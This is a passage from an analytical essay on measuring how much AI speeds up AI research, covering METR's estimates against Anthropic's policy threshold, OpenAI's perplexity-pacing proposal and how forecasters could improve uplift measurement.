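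Whether Anthropic has crossed the threshold of 2 depends partly on which acceleration counts. METR's estimates imply a factor of about 1.7 if only AI's contribution counts. If all acceleration counts, the factor is 1.9, and the choice of baseline or models could put it above or below 2. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, reads the report and the policy as showing that Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. In a separate review, METR called this only plausible for the July models and agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from those models was low.

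The uncertainty also matters for how a company should write such a rule. METR's 95% interval for the total acceleration runs from 1.5 to 2.8. If we treat the interval as a probability distribution with a median of 1.9, there is roughly a 40% chance that the true factor is above 2. A rule that applies when there is at least a 25% chance that the factor is above 2 would already require action, while one that applies only when the best estimate passes 2 would not.

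Anthropic calculates its own capability index, chooses which unreleased models to test and decides what outsiders may publish. It could stay below 2 without falsifying anything by choosing a faster baseline period, leaving out its newest models, or reporting a number close to 2 as below 2. According to Brinsa, METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two". Anthropic has some defence, because in its private report it judged its central estimate of just under 2 more likely to be too high than too low.

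Anthropic's interests are likely to put pressure on this measure, but they could push it up or down. Crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to do expensive security work, and would be awkward after its chief executive's September call for the industry to slow down. But investors may welcome fast progress, and KSL reported that Anthropic was planning a stock market listing in the month METR's report came out. No public evidence shows that Anthropic has manipulated the measure. Problems with the wording of its public report are better documented than any with the calculation behind it.

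Outside access makes such choices harder to hide. METR could compare the public and private reports, and Anthropic has promised to analyze where it stands against its own policy, according to McCandlish's statement in ETV Bharat. A company could also name the benchmarks, baseline and models before it knows the result.

OpenAI has proposed pacing the industry by a different measure, the perplexity of models in pretraining, which is the main stage of training on text. In *AI #196*, thezvi reports that the company published how its models' perplexity has improved over time and asked others to do the same. Perplexity is e raised to the loss, so a model with a perplexity of 8 is as uncertain about the next token as if it were choosing between 8 equally likely ones. Perplexity is harder to improve through narrow practice than a coding benchmark score, as long as the test text stays secret. But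 it depends on the text and on how a model divides it into tokens, so companies would have to agree on both. Perplexity in pretraining also doesn't measure gains from later stages of training. If governments limited how fast it could improve, companies could put more effort into teaching models to reason, and AI could keep progressing without any change in the measure.

### What forecasters do about it

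Using several measures helps most when they disagree. According to the newsletter Second Thoughts, the AI Futures forecasters graded their own AI 2027 scenario and found that the world was moving at 65% of the predicted pace. Revenue at the leading companies was 80% of the prediction, and has since passed it. Uplift, the speedup from AI, was at only 17%. After METR's report, the same forecasters put uplift five months ahead of the scenario. A single average would have hidden that the forecasters had very little idea how much AI was helping researchers.

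Better measurements of uplift would therefore improve forecasts more than another conventional benchmark. METR's note on the simpler model suggests repeating randomised trials over several years, listing the tasks that companies automate each year, and giving older models the work that people now do with newer ones. The last would help show how much automation increases with each gain in capability, the quantity v that dominates Kwa's forecast.

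A forecaster can also give results on private tasks more weight than results on public ones, but private results still don't show what time horizon or score an AI system needs before it can replace a company's researchers. Naam argues that forecasters should now rely more on records of real work inside AI companies. Those records are more direct evidence of whether AI can replace researchers, though companies decide which ones to publish.

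Forecasters can avoid part of the problem by predicting events instead of scores. The automated coder milestone is already defined this way, by what a company would rather give up. But no company is likely to face that choice, so forecasters could still disagree about whether the milestone had passed. The Forecasting Research Institute's question has a clearer test because its panellists can vote on whether AGI exists, but what the question means then depends on who is on the panel. Questions about how many human researchers a company employs, or how much revenue its audited accounts show, are harder to dispute. They also cover less of what people want to know, since a company could keep its researchers for legal or commercial reasons long after AI had taken over most of their work.
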